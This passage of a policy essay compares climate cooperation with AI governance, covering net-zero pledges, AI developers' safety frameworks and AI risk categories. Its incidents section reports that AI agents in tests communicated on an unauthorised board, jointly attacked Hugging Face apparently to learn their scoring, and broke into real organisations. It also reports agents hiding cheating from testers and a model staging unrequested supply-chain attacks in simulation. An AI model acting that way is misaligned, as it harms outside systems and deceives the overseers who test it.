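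The first possibility has some force. Fear of skin cancer and the ozone hole produced the trade rules and the fund, so delegates in 2016 did not have to invent them. HFC use was growing by 10 to 15% a year largely because the Protocol had banned the alternatives, so it was natural for its members to deal with the consequences. But people needed instruments to detect the ozone hole, and the cancers it causes, like Chernobyl's, are scattered among millions of others. Fear for the ozone layer also can't explain cuts in HFCs, which don't damage it. The earlier scare mainly left behind working institutions that governments trusted.

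Those institutions alone have not been enough to bring nitrous oxide into the Protocol. The gas both warms the planet and destroys ozone, so it has a better claim to a place there than HFCs had. But Refindustry's *ABRAVA tracks Montreal Protocol talks affecting Brazil’s HVACR sector* (2026) reports that a proposal to add it failed in July 2026 for lack of consensus. Most human nitrous oxide emissions come from fertiliser and manure on farms, and farmers have no simple substitute for nitrogen. One failure proves little, since the HFC proposal took seven years to succeed.

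That makes cost the stronger explanation, although some HFC cuts cost more than a pure free rider would pay. The EPA says that its looser rules will save $976 million by 2050. That is about $14 for each extra tonne emitted, or about $35 using the agency's headline figure of $2.4 billion. Nordhaus's selfish American government would pay no more than $4 a tonne. These cuts were probably among the more expensive, since companies went to court over them and the government dropped them once it could do so without breaking the treaty.

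Costs also depend partly on the rules. Durwood Zaelke, whose institute campaigns for faster cuts in HFCs, argues in Mint's *Kigali Amendment at 10* (2026) that binding schedules gave manufacturers a reason to invest in substitutes, because they could see when the market for the old chemicals would shrink. The European car rule fits his account, since the law came before the substitute. But that law was European, and the substitute was already on sale when the Kigali Amendment was adopted in 2016.

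The Kigali Amendment shows that gradual, disputed harm can produce binding law, though illegible harm may still prevent binding agreements that are expensive. It also suggests that negotiators should ask who makes the harmful product and whether they have anything else to sell. Refrigerant makers had other products to sell, but most oil companies and coal-exporting countries do not yet have a replacement that would earn them as much.

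## Can cities, regions and companies stand in for states?

Thousands of cities, regions and companies have set their own limits on carbon dioxide, in some cases because their national government refused to. Refrigerant makers, by contrast, cut their HFCs because their governments have accepted limits.

On 1 June 2017, the day President Trump announced the first American withdrawal from the Paris Agreement, the governors of California, New York and Washington founded the US Climate Alliance. Its members promised to meet the American Paris target collectively. About two dozen governors now belong, and their states hold more than half of the country's people. A few days later, more than 1,200 governors, mayors, companies and universities signed a declaration called "We Are Still In", and the number of signatories eventually approached 4,000. Race to Zero, a UN-backed campaign that began in 2020,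 asks cities, companies and investors around the world to halve their emissions by about 2030 and reach net zero by 2050.

Net Zero Tracker's *Net Zero Stocktake 2026* covers countries, regions in the 25 largest emitting nations, cities of more than 500,000 people and about 2,000 of the largest listed companies.

| | Number tracked | With a net-zero target in 2020 | With one in November 2026 | Share in 2026 |
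|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countries | 198 | 127 | 137 | 69% |
| States and regions | 722 | 73 | 212 | 29% |
| Cities | 1,185 | 155 | 331 | 28% |
| Companies | 1,957 | 417 | 1,246 | 64% |

The number of net-zero targets has stopped growing. It was 1,935 in September 2025 and is now 1,926. Most of the targets are also weak. Although 78% of companies with a net-zero target have published a plan for reaching it, only 11% meet all seven of the tracker's minimum criteria for a credible plan. In G7 countries, 68% of large cities have a target, compared with 5% in low-income countries.

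### What the pledges could add

When the American government dropped its net-zero target in 2025, the share of the world economy under a national target fell from 93% to 77%, according to Net Zero Tracker's *Net Zero Stocktake 2025* (2025). Counting the 19 American states that kept their own targets raises the share to 83%. The states replaced a little over a third of the lost coverage, but these figures don't show how much they will cut emissions.

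Estimates of the cuts depend heavily on the baseline. In its 2018 Emissions Gap Report, UNEP calculated that the existing pledges of cities, regions and companies, if all were met, would bring world emissions in 2030 to 1.5 to 2.2 billion tonnes below the level expected under the national policies of the time. If governments also met their own Paris pledges, these pledges would cut only a further 0.2 to 0.7 billion tonnes, at most about 1% of current emissions.

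Adding local and company pledges to national ones can count the same cut more than once. Suppose a country promises to cut 100 million tonnes, a state inside it promises 30 million and a power company in that state promises 10 million. If the power company's cut helps the state meet its target, and the state's cut helps the country meet its own, the total is 100 million, not 140 million. Increases elsewhere can also offset part of a local cut. American fuel-economy rules apply to the average of all the cars a manufacturer sells, so a company that sold more efficient cars in California could sell less efficient ones in other states. In 2012 the economists Lawrence Goulder, Mark Jacobsen and Arthur van Benthem estimated that this would offset about 65% of the savings from new cars in the states that had adopted California's stricter limits.

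Double counting shrinks when the national government gives up its target, because a state's cuts no longer count towards a national promise. Pledges by states and cities therefore add most in a country like the United States today, but the national government is also most likely to obstruct them there. In June 2025 President Trump signed a resolution cancelling the federal permission under which California planned to end sales of new petrol cars by 2035, and the state went to court to get it back.

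### What happened to the targets for 2020

Some corporate climate targets have now fallen due. Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025), in *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, followed 1,041 companies that had told CDP, a non-profit that collects environmental data, that they would cut emissions by 2020. The targets ran for more than three years and covered at least 80% of the emissions from a company's own operations or from the energy it bought. The companies' own operations produced about 5% of world emissions. By 2021, 633 companies (61%) reported that they had met their targets, 88 (8%) had missed them, and 320 (31%) had stopped mentioning them without disclosing the result.

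In the last group, some companies had replaced the 2020 target with a tougher one for a later year, and together they cut emissions about as fast as the companies that succeeded. Others seem to have dropped a target they were going to miss. Where the vanished target was a fixed quantity of emissions, researchers could calculate the result, and 63% of these targets would have failed. The pandemic explains little of this, since only 15% of the group stopped reporting on their targets in 2020 itself. Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025) reported that Finnair's 2020 target disappeared from its financial statements and two new ones took its place.

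Companies faced few consequences for missing a target. Jiang and colleagues detected no significant change in share prices, press sentiment, shareholder proposals or environmental ratings after a failure, although announcing a target had improved a company's press and ratings. Journalists covered only three of the 88 failures, and all three companies (FedEx, Kraft Heinz and Gildan) had admitted the failure in their own reports. FedEx and Kraft Heinz shares then did about 4% and 6% worse than expected over the following days. Two share prices are weak evidence, but they suggest that investors penalize a company for missing a target only if it admits the failure.

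The 61% success rate measures compliance, and the companies reported it themselves. It is harder to establish whether the targets are effective. According to Klement, in *About those net zero targets*, Simon Dietz and Nikolaus Hastreiter found that large companies' emissions were on average about 15% lower three years after they adopted a net-zero target, but the companies varied so much that chance could explain the drop. Most of these targets are for 2040 or 2050, so a clearer effect may still appear. A report on more than 550 companies, summarised by the London School of Economics (LSE), gives reason for doubt. The share whose plans for 2050 fit a 1.5°C limit has risen from 9% to 30% since 2020, but about three-quarters are off course for 2027–28 and for 2035.

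### The end of the Net-Zero Banking Alliance

In 2021, banks founded the Net-Zero Banking Alliance under the UN and jointly promised to align their lending with net zero by 2050. At its peak the alliance had nearly 150 members with more than 40% of the world's banking assets, according to Mexico Business News' *UN-Backed Net-Zero Banking Alliance Shuts Down* (2025). The remaining members voted to close it on 3 October 2025.

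Republican politicians had been arguing for three years that the alliance was illegal. Competitors who agree to restrict what they sell can break antitrust law, and some members of Congress said banks did this by agreeing to lend less to oil and coal companies. The alliance's defenders answered that each bank set its own targets. No court decided the question, but the prospect of an expensive lawsuit and of losing business from states that disliked the alliance was reason enough to leave, even for a bank that expected to win. The six largest American banks left between early December 2024 and early January 2025, shortly before President Trump returned to office, and Canadian banks followed within weeks. Singapore Law Watch's *Regulators, industry groups may need to fill gap* (2025) notes that the alliance tried to keep its remaining members by loosening its membership requirements. Large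 European banks still left in summer 2025.

The asset managers' net-zero initiative suspended its work in January 2025 after BlackRock, the largest asset manager, had left. It later resumed, but Bloomberg's *Net Zero Group for Asset Managers Walks Back Membership Goals* (2025) reports that it no longer asks members to aim for net zero by 2050.

Five of the six big American banks that left the alliance still had their own climate targets in March 2025, according to Sierra Club's *US Banks Quit Climate Alliances and Targets*. Wells Fargo had abandoned its targets. The Sierra Club, which campaigns for stricter targets, thought the remaining ones were too weak to meet global climate goals.

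The antitrust complaint reflects a problem that extends beyond banking. A bank that stops financing a coal mine achieves little if a rival lends the money instead, so the banks needed a joint commitment strong enough to keep rivals from doing so. But the more firmly competitors hold one another to a restriction, the more their agreement resembles a cartel. Governments can avoid this problem by writing the restriction into law.

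### What holds a pledge in place

Jiang and colleagues favour disclosure rules as the remedy, but their own figures complicate the case. In countries that required companies to publish environmental data, 57% of the companies met their targets, compared with 71% elsewhere, and the difference came mostly from targets that disappeared. One possible reason is that companies under scrutiny would rather drop a target than be seen to miss it. Another is that companies elsewhere claimed successes that nobody checked. Either way, requiring companies to publish their emissions is not enough unless they must also report on every target they have announced. *Schrödinger's Net Zero Target* (Tatlow, 2026) contrasts climate targets, which a company can quietly reword, with financial accounts, which have to follow strict standards. Net Zero Tracker found this year that, among the 50 largest listed companies,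 more had weakened or dropped targets than had strengthened them.

Courts can rule against a company's misleading climate claims more easily than they can order it to cut emissions. In October 2025 a Paris court ruled that the oil company TotalEnergies had misled consumers by advertising its ambition to be carbon neutral by 2050 while it was still expanding oil and gas production. The safest response to such a ruling is to stop advertising the ambition, which does not reduce emissions. In 2021 a Dutch court ordered Shell to reduce its emissions by 45% by 2030. An appeal court overturned the 45% target in 2024, although it agreed that Shell had a duty to limit its emissions.

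Large customers have a simpler kind of power. Apple wants its suppliers to make its products with renewable electricity by 2030, and a supplier that refuses risks losing Apple's orders. This pressure lasts only as long as the customer cares, and it covers only the part of a factory's output that the customer buys.

State law is the strongest of these supports. A California statute of 2016 requires the state to cut its emissions to 40% below 1990 levels by 2030, so a governor who wanted to abandon the target would have to persuade the legislature to repeal it. Governors can leave the US Climate Alliance without legislation, and Montana and Nevada left after electing Republican governors. Courts can enforce a statute against a governor, but this can take time. Virginia's legislature had voted to join a carbon market with other eastern states, and Governor Glenn Youngkin took the state out at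 the end of 2023. A judge ruled eleven months later that he had no authority to do so, but power plants had not had to buy allowances in the meantime.

Company targets have survived better than the alliances. Net Zero Tracker's *Global net zero commitments rise, even as U.S. federal government retreats* (2025) attributes this to clearer standards, national regulation and companies' wish to protect money they have already invested. If regulation is part of the reason, companies partly rely on states and can't fully replace them.

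### Promises by AI developers

Frontier AI developers began with voluntary promises too. In September 2023 Anthropic, the developer of Claude, published a Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic described the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophe unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research institute GovAI, Williams and Freund count eleven other companies that have since adopted similar frameworks.

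On 24 February 2026 Anthropic rewrote the policy and dropped the implied pledge to pause. Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons: tests were too ambiguous to show whether a model had crossed a danger line, the political climate had turned against regulation, and a single company could not meet the strictest requirements alone. These resemble three explanations for weak climate policy, namely harm that is hard to see, domestic opposition and the futility of acting alone. Anthropic profits from continuing, so its account of why it could not stop deserves the same caution as an oil company's. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who told TIME that it made no sense to make such commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

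The old pledge was weaker than it looked. Williams and Freund point to a footnote that let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a rival was about to reach the same capabilities without equivalent protection. They add that the old policy gave the company a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a threshold, since that would have triggered expensive measures or a pause. They prefer an honest, weaker promise to one that the company would have broken. But they also fear that other developers will use the change as an excuse, and that Anthropic will mostly be judging its own compliance. The blogger Zvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that less forgiving critics concluded that no laboratory's safety promise is worth much.

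Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) still commits the company to delay in two situations. If it is clearly ahead in building a model that could replace or greatly speed up top research teams, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that the risk of catastrophe is contained. If all its competitors at that level can already make such an argument, it will delay until it can too. In a close race against careless rivals, the case people worry about most, the company says only that it would strongly consider pausing. The policy does provide for published risk reports and, about once a year, an outside review of whether the company followed its own procedures.

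On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's new name for AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists its four layers: internal controls on frontier models, an internal team that checks those controls, an independent outside auditor, and a board committee that receives the reports and makes sure problems are fixed. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no legal force, though its text allows that the measures might become law. Microsoft's chief executive attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord*.

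The promise of an outside auditor goes further than most companies' climate targets did in 2020. However, the accord names no common auditor or testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out, so each company can choose its own. The auditor reports to the board, and none of the four layers requires the company to publish the findings, which is a concern given Jiang's vanished targets.

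State law has started to close this gap. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest frontier developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report serious incidents to the state. A developer that makes an important change to its framework must publish the new version, with its reasons, within 30 days. It may not make materially false statements about its compliance. The state can fine it up to $1 million per violation, which is small for the companies covered, since all have revenue above $500 million a year. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also requires a published framework and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois bars employers from using AI in ways that discriminate against workers or job applicants, and bars companies from selling AI as a substitute for a licensed therapist. The Illinois laws regulate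 particular uses of AI that harm identifiable people, which is much easier than legislating about a catastrophe that has not happened.

California's law would not have stopped Anthropic from dropping its pledge to pause, but it would have kept the company from doing so without saying so publicly. Most of the climate targets for 2020 lacked even that safeguard. Like state climate laws, California's law faces federal opposition. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.

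### Where the parallel fails

A city that cuts its emissions by a tonne helps the climate a little, whatever other cities do. Anthropic claims that a pause by one careful developer could make everyone less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace of development. In the hundred-country example, this would be like a cut that harmed every country. The closest equivalent in climate policy is carbon leakage, where emissions move to countries with looser rules. If the claim is right, a lone AI developer has less reason to keep its promise than a lone city. Williams and Freund accept that the problem is real, but think a pause would have been a credible signal of danger and might have moved others to act.

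Emissions are also far easier to check than AI risk. Jiang and colleagues could recalculate whether a company had met its target because everybody counts tonnes of carbon dioxide in much the same way. AI developers have no such unit for risk. If a developer announces a "strong argument" that its model is safe, auditors have to judge that argument, and competent auditors may disagree.

In one respect, local governments have more power over AI than over climate change. California produces less than 1% of the world's greenhouse gases, so even a perfect state climate law would barely change the total. But at least five of the six companies that signed the accord have their headquarters there, so its legislature can regulate a large share of the world's frontier AI development, as long as Congress and the federal courts allow it.

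## Which AI risks resemble climate change and which resemble sudden catastrophe

"AI risk" covers harms that have little in common. A tonne of carbon dioxide does the same damage wherever it comes from, but a chatbot that flatters a lonely user and an AI agent that breaks into a company's servers need different remedies. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) sorts the harms by cause: misuse, where people use AI to do damage; misalignment, where an AI system pursues goals its makers did not intend; and systemic risk, which comes from the way AI fits into economies and institutions, without anyone intending the result. This helps identify whose behaviour has to change, but is less useful for judging whether governments would notice the harm in time or gain from a treaty against it.

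Six other features bear on those questions. Harm is clear to people when it arrives quickly and they can easily trace its cause. A known danger line can make countries want to cooperate, as the threshold games showed. Governments can learn from a first disaster only if they can recover from it. How much a country gains by preventing the harm depends on who bears it, and how many actors have to agree depends on how many can cause it. The ratings below are judgements, and some are close calls.

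| Risk | Onset | Tracing the cause | Known danger line | Reversible | Who bears the harm | Who can cause it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climate change, for comparison | Decades | Hard, needs models | Only political targets | Hardly, for centuries | Everyone, the poor most | Every country |
| Labour displacement | Years | Hard, needs statistics | None | Partly | Workers where firms automate | Millions of employers, few suppliers |
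| Degraded information | Years | Hard | None | Unclear | The public in most countries | Almost anyone online |
| Concentration of power | Years | Fairly easy, since ownership is on record | None | Less so with time | Everyone outside a small group | A few companies and states |
| Dependence on AI systems | Years | Hard, mostly private | None | Partly | Users, then those they serve | Developers and their users |
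| AI-aided biological attack | Days to weeks | Outbreak easy, AI's part hard | Only companies' own | No | Possibly everyone | Unknown, more as models improve |
| Large cyberattack | Minutes to days | Moderate, from logs | Only companies' own | Mostly | The target and its customers | States, criminals, AI agents |
| Abrupt loss of control | Hours to months | Depends on records | None | Perhaps not | Possibly everyone | A few frontier developers |

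### One row in full: labour displacement

Employers replace workers over years, often by not hiring, which makes the cause hard to trace. A graduate who can't find a job sees only that few firms are advertising, and interest rates may be the reason. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...*, put employment among 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI at 19% below that of their peers. This is the same kind of evidence as an estimate that warming made a flood more likely. It can be good evidence about a group without identifying any one person whom AI kept out of work.

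Nobody knows of a level of unemployment beyond which the damage suddenly becomes much worse. An employer can reverse job losses by hiring again, but an accountant who has spent ten years doing something else may not come back. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes a worse path, in which people who lose their jobs can no longer afford basic necessities and lose their autonomy. By then they would have little bargaining power to reverse these losses.

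Automation is less like climate change in who bears the harm. Most of the harm falls on workers in the country where the firm automates, so a government that retrains them keeps most of the benefit, but it would keep only a small share of the benefit from cutting emissions. A government that slows automation on its own may still lose business to one that doesn't, which is closer to carbon leakage than to free riding.

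Millions of employers decide whether to automate, but only a few companies supply the most capable models, so regulators could act at the source, as they did with refrigerants. However, refrigerant makers had a substitute to sell, and AI developers have no obvious substitute for labour-saving software. Overall, labour displacement resembles climate change more in why people overlook it than in why states might fail to cooperate.

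### Decisive and accumulative risk

Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, distinguishes two ways AI could cause human extinction or a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. On the *decisive* route, the cause is an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a superintelligent system taking over factories and power grids to pursue a badly chosen goal. On the *accumulative* route, smaller disruptions build up and weaken society's ability to recover, until a triggering event causes a collapse. She compares this to greenhouse gas emissions, which seem minor individually but not in total.

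The routes also differ in how harm spreads. A decisive catastrophe comes from a single source that reaches nearly everything, and each resource it acquires helps it acquire more. An accumulative catastrophe comes from many sources that each affect a few sectors, and the effects then amplify one another.

Her scenario is set in 2040. Automation has removed nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, fabricated content has made rational public debate almost impossible, and governments watch their citizens constantly. Then an AI-driven cyberattack blacks out power grids on three continents. Markets crash, riots spread, and governments that can no longer coordinate slide into wars. The scenario is gradual for more than a decade and sudden at the end, so an "accumulative" risk can still end in disaster.

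Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity's prospects. She replies that modern societies are far more tightly linked, and that COVID-19 showed how quickly a local crisis can become global. But economies recovered from COVID-19, and the same links carried vaccines around the world, so the pandemic is better evidence that crises spread than that they become permanent. She also considers the objection that nobody could track so many small interactions. She agrees that the complexity is real, and says monitors should look for early signs of instability. However, they would have to know what counts as a sign, and she leaves setting critical thresholds to other work. Climate scientists have not located the climate's critical thresholds either, although the physics is much better understood.

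For decisive risk, she proposes central control of the most advanced AI development, modeled on nuclear non-proliferation. For accumulative risk, she proposes many sector regulators who share data, much as financial supervisors watch for risks to the whole banking system.

### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state through small improvements in AI, without a final disaster and even if no AI system ever tries to seize power.

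The argument starts from the observation that large institutions have served people partly because they needed them. Employers needed workers, states needed taxpayers, and cultures that left their members unable to support themselves tended to die out. If AI systems do the work better and more cheaply, institutions need people less and have less reason to look after them. Voters and shareholders keep their formal rights, but officials and managers increasingly act on advice that only AI systems can produce. These losses reinforce one another, because people who earn less have less political weight, and a state that no longer depends on their taxes has less reason to restore their income.

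*thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper, contains the most developed objections. The first is that although people may stop earning wages, some will still own the companies and machines, and AI advisers can invest on their behalf. Power would then probably become extremely concentrated among a few people, which is bad but different from everyone losing power. The critic guesses that total disempowerment despite well-aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

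*Also very rough response*, a comment thread, argues that ownership depends on a state willing to enforce it. Someone who loses their savings but can still work will not starve, whereas a pensioner who loses a pension might. The thread also argues that nominal control can become empty. British officials have collected customs in the monarch's name since about the 13th century. Monarchs once had a large say in the duties and could spend the money, but now they have almost no say in either. A commenter objects that this is a poor example of losing power quietly, since Charles I was executed and Parliament's side drove out James II. The objection seems right about England, which makes its kings a better precedent for losing power through open struggle than for losing it gradually.

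The critic next argues that leaders would see the danger coming. Only a few states and companies lead in AI, they will deal with each other repeatedly, and they will have truthful AI advisers, so they should be able to agree on limits. The reply in the thread is that parties who cooperate must still bargain over how to divide the gains, and no split is obviously correct. Climate diplomacy supports part of each position. Governments have had excellent advice since 1990 and still quarrel over who should cut emissions first, so good information is not enough. But climate talks involve 198 parties, and models of free riding suggest that a handful of large players can cooperate considerably better.

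The climate record is direct evidence on the last objection, which is that slow harm leaves time to respond, so researchers should put off work on it until they can see it better. Because climate change came on slowly, governments had more than four decades after the Charney report to respond, and they used that time partly to make solar power cheap and partly to argue. They also may not see AI's effects more clearly with time. The *Preliminary Report* of the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, published in July 2026, warns that governments may get clear evidence only after it is too late to act on it.

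In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) argues that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's team describe societies that drift towards catastrophe without serious opposition, and that both include feedback only where it makes things worse. Real people form movements, strike, and change their minds about a technology. He thinks the most consequential disruption may come from conflict over the expected arrival of very powerful AI, before the AI itself does much, and he calls such a break a "social singularity". Political conflict would then make a gradual risk sudden.

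He slightly overstates the case against Kasirzadeh. Citizens in her account do resist surveillance, though this only provokes more of it, and she allows for temporary recoveries. The larger point stands, but opposition doesn't always restrain harm, since the best organised movement in the history of climate policy was the one that opposed it.

### What 2026 shows about the gradual harms

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for early signs of dependence in 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. They used software that summarises conversations without showing researchers the text, and rated each conversation for its *potential* to distort the user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. Losing a skill does not count by itself, because a driver who relies on satellite navigation and forgets how to steer by the stars is no less able to live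 by her own values.

The most common severe problem, a serious risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. Some users asked for fully written romantic messages and seemed to send them unchanged, and a few later regretted it. Among conversations submitted with user feedback, moderate or severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The team can't tell why, because the kind of person who leaves feedback may have changed. Users also rated these conversations more favorably than average. Weber thinks people need to worry about a risk before they act, and they will worry little about a harm they enjoy.

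The study has considerable limits. Transcripts rarely show what a person did next, and the study covers only one company's product. Two of its four researchers worked at that company, and the other two had helped write the gradual disempowerment paper. Still, it measures something previously known mostly through anecdote.

The evidence on the other gradual harms is thinner. On information, *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al., 2026) reports that AI beat debate champions at persuasion and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Someone could use this ability to mislead people, but the finding doesn't show how much worse informed the public has become. On concentration of power, Tom's Hardware (2026) reports that Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to invest about $725 billion between them in 2026, 77% more than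 the year before. Spending of this size reduces the number of companies that can compete, but money is only one source of power, and here it is divided among four rivals.

### A trial of AI help in the laboratory

The best public evidence on AI-aided biological attacks is a randomised trial published in February 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues). It gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence, without teaching them the techniques. The trial randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading chatbots of the time, with the chatbots' safety filters for dangerous biology switched off.

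Four of the 77 people with chatbots completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without. The chatbot group did better at growing cells (69% against 55%), though chance could just about explain that gap, and got further through nearly every step. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.7 to 2.6. Both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource.

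The trial offers only limited reassurance. Only nine people finished, so it could not rule out that chatbots more than double a novice's chances. It also tested models from mid-2025, and later ones are much more capable. Anthropic's *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (2026) states that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", although Anthropic judged that the model had not crossed the company's threshold for novel weapons. This is a developer's assessment, and it concerns skilled groups, whom the trial did not study, so both findings can be true.

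### The incidents of 2026

From 11 to 13 July, intruders attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. The site disclosed the attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI concluded that its own AI agents had probably carried it out during a test of their hacking skills. The testing group METR (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. Around 700 of them joined the attack, and they seem to have done so mainly to find out how the test scored them.

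On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests. A malicious software package from one of the models ran on 15 systems, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). An incident involving the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, is of the same kind.

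In all these cases someone could date the harm and trace it to an AI system, which no one can do for most climate damage. But the damage was small, and nothing comparable to WannaCry's effect on British hospitals followed. The cases are also weaker evidence of loss of control than they first appear, because OpenAI could contain its agents once it knew about them. They do show that a large group of agents can coordinate against their instructions without any long-term plan to take power, which some sceptics had thought would be necessary for trouble on this scale.

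The tracing was also harder than it looks in hindsight. OpenAI needed about a week to connect the attack to its own test, and Anthropic's faulty tests went back to April, more than three months before the disclosure. Both companies had logs to consult. Investigators would have found it much harder to trace a freely downloadable model running on computers rented under a false name.

Simulations suggest that larger incidents are possible. Britain's AI Security Institute tested an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with its cyber safeguards off. In 29.2% of runs, the model carried out an attack nobody had asked for by tampering with software that others would install. An earlier model did so in 6.3% of runs (The Next Web, *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*, 2026). The attacks affected no real computers, and the released version refuses advanced hacking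 requests. The runs did not test how well such safeguards would hold against a determined attacker.

### Slow growth, sudden event

Several sudden risks build up gradually. The ability to break into a power grid grows over successive models, much as carbon dioxide accumulates in the air, but someone could then use it in an afternoon. OpenAI first treated a model as "High" risk for hacking in February 2026, in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card*, and by September it had placed Astra at "Critical", the next level up, according to its *Path to Astra*. No disaster accompanied either step. OpenAI chose these thresholds itself, and as with the 1.5°C goal, crossing one does not show what will happen next.

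AI capability thresholds have one advantage over climate targets. Developers can test a model's abilities before anyone misuses them, whereas nobody can test the effects of a warmer Greenland in advance. But only precise warnings helped in the laboratory games, and AI thresholds can be harder to keep precise because a model's abilities can change between rounds of negotiations.

### Damage without a culprit

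The cause of a sudden harm can also be hard to establish. Suppose a new pathogen spreads next year. Everyone would know when the outbreak began, but its origin might remain in dispute, as COVID-19's has. If investigators did trace it to a laboratory and a culprit, they would still have to show that AI had made the difference. That would mean recovering the culprit's conversations with the AI and judging whether the same person would have succeeded without them. Hong and colleagues studied that question with 153 volunteers and could not settle it.

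Smaller harms to individual people are also hard to trace to a cause. Sharma and colleagues found signs that some users came to believe conspiracy theories a chatbot had endorsed, and then acted on them. Some of these users would have believed the theories without the chatbot, but nobody can tell which ones, just as nobody can tell which cancers Chernobyl caused.

Military use of AI may combine gradual and sudden risks. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that people could lose control of military systems in steps too subtle to detect until they have already given up their authority. Suppose officers approve nearly every target that a system recommends, and a strike hits a hospital. An inquiry would quickly find the officer who signed the order, but it would need years of records to discover that nobody in the unit had rejected a recommendation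 for months.

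## What each explanation predicts for AI agreements

Two countries hold most of the world's capacity to build frontier AI. According to The Next Web's *UN's first global AI science panel* (2026), the United States controls about three-quarters of the computing power in the leading AI supercomputers, and China about 15%. Together they produce less than half of the world's greenhouse gases. Because of that difference alone, the climate record can't be used directly as a forecast for AI.

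### How the incentives differ from those for emissions

Agreement on AI is easier because so few countries lead in it. In Nordhaus's free-rider model, only groups of two or three countries are stable. Groups that small are far from enough to protect the climate, but an agreement between two countries with nine-tenths of the computing power could determine most of what happens in frontier AI.

The gains from being ahead in AI make agreement harder than it is on climate. A country that cuts its emissions may lose some factories, but a country that holds back on AI could lose a military and commercial lead to its main rival. But a disaster caused by a reckless developer may well strike the developer's own country. This makes agreement easier, because a government that restrains its developers protects its own people, whereas most of the benefit of an American emissions cut goes to foreigners.

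An example with invented numbers shows how these two features interact. Two states can each race or hold back. A state that races while the other holds back gains a lead worth 10, and the other loses 10. The chance of a disaster that hurts both is 5% if one state races and 7% if both do. The table gives each state's average result for a disaster that harms each state by 100 and for one that harms each by 400.

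| | Disaster costs 100 | Disaster costs 400 |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold back | 0 | 0 |
| Race while the other holds back | 5 | −10 |
| Hold back while the other races | −15 | −30 |
| Both race | −7 | −28 |

If the disaster would mean a loss of 100, each state does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. If the loss would be 400, a state that expects its rival to hold back will hold back too, so the states face a coordination problem. Making governments more afraid of the disaster changes the game here, even if no one knows where a threshold lies. Greater fear helped much less in Nordhaus's model of emissions.

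But both states have to see a high enough chance of disaster. A government that puts the chance of disaster from its own racing at 1% will race even when the loss from disaster is 400, because it still expects to gain 6. Each state also has to be able to see what the other is doing, because a state that expects its rival to race will race as well, even when the loss is 400.

Rapid change makes agreement harder. The IPCC takes five to seven years to complete an assessment, while *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) puts the American lead over China in AI at about seven months. Such a small gap may itself be dangerous. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025), a review of 43 works, describes a model of a technology race in which closely matched rivals pose a particular danger.

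Checking compliance is harder too, except for computing power. Chips are physical and come from a handful of suppliers, so inspectors could count them about as well as they count coal plants. The behaviour of a finished model is harder to check. Britain's AI Security Institute has said its tests cannot certify a system as safe. OpenAI's agents also hid their attempts to cheat during the tests that led to the Hugging Face break-in, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*. Volkswagen's diesel cars also hid their real emissions during tests, but only because engineers had programmed them to.

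### Predictions that events could contradict

| Explanation | Prediction for AI | What would contradict it |
|---|---|---|
| Illegible harm | The United States and China accept no costly binding limits on frontier AI before a disaster that people can date and trace to an AI system, and accept some within about three years of one | Binding limits adopted on forecasts alone, or a deadly and quickly traced disaster that leads only to duties to notify |
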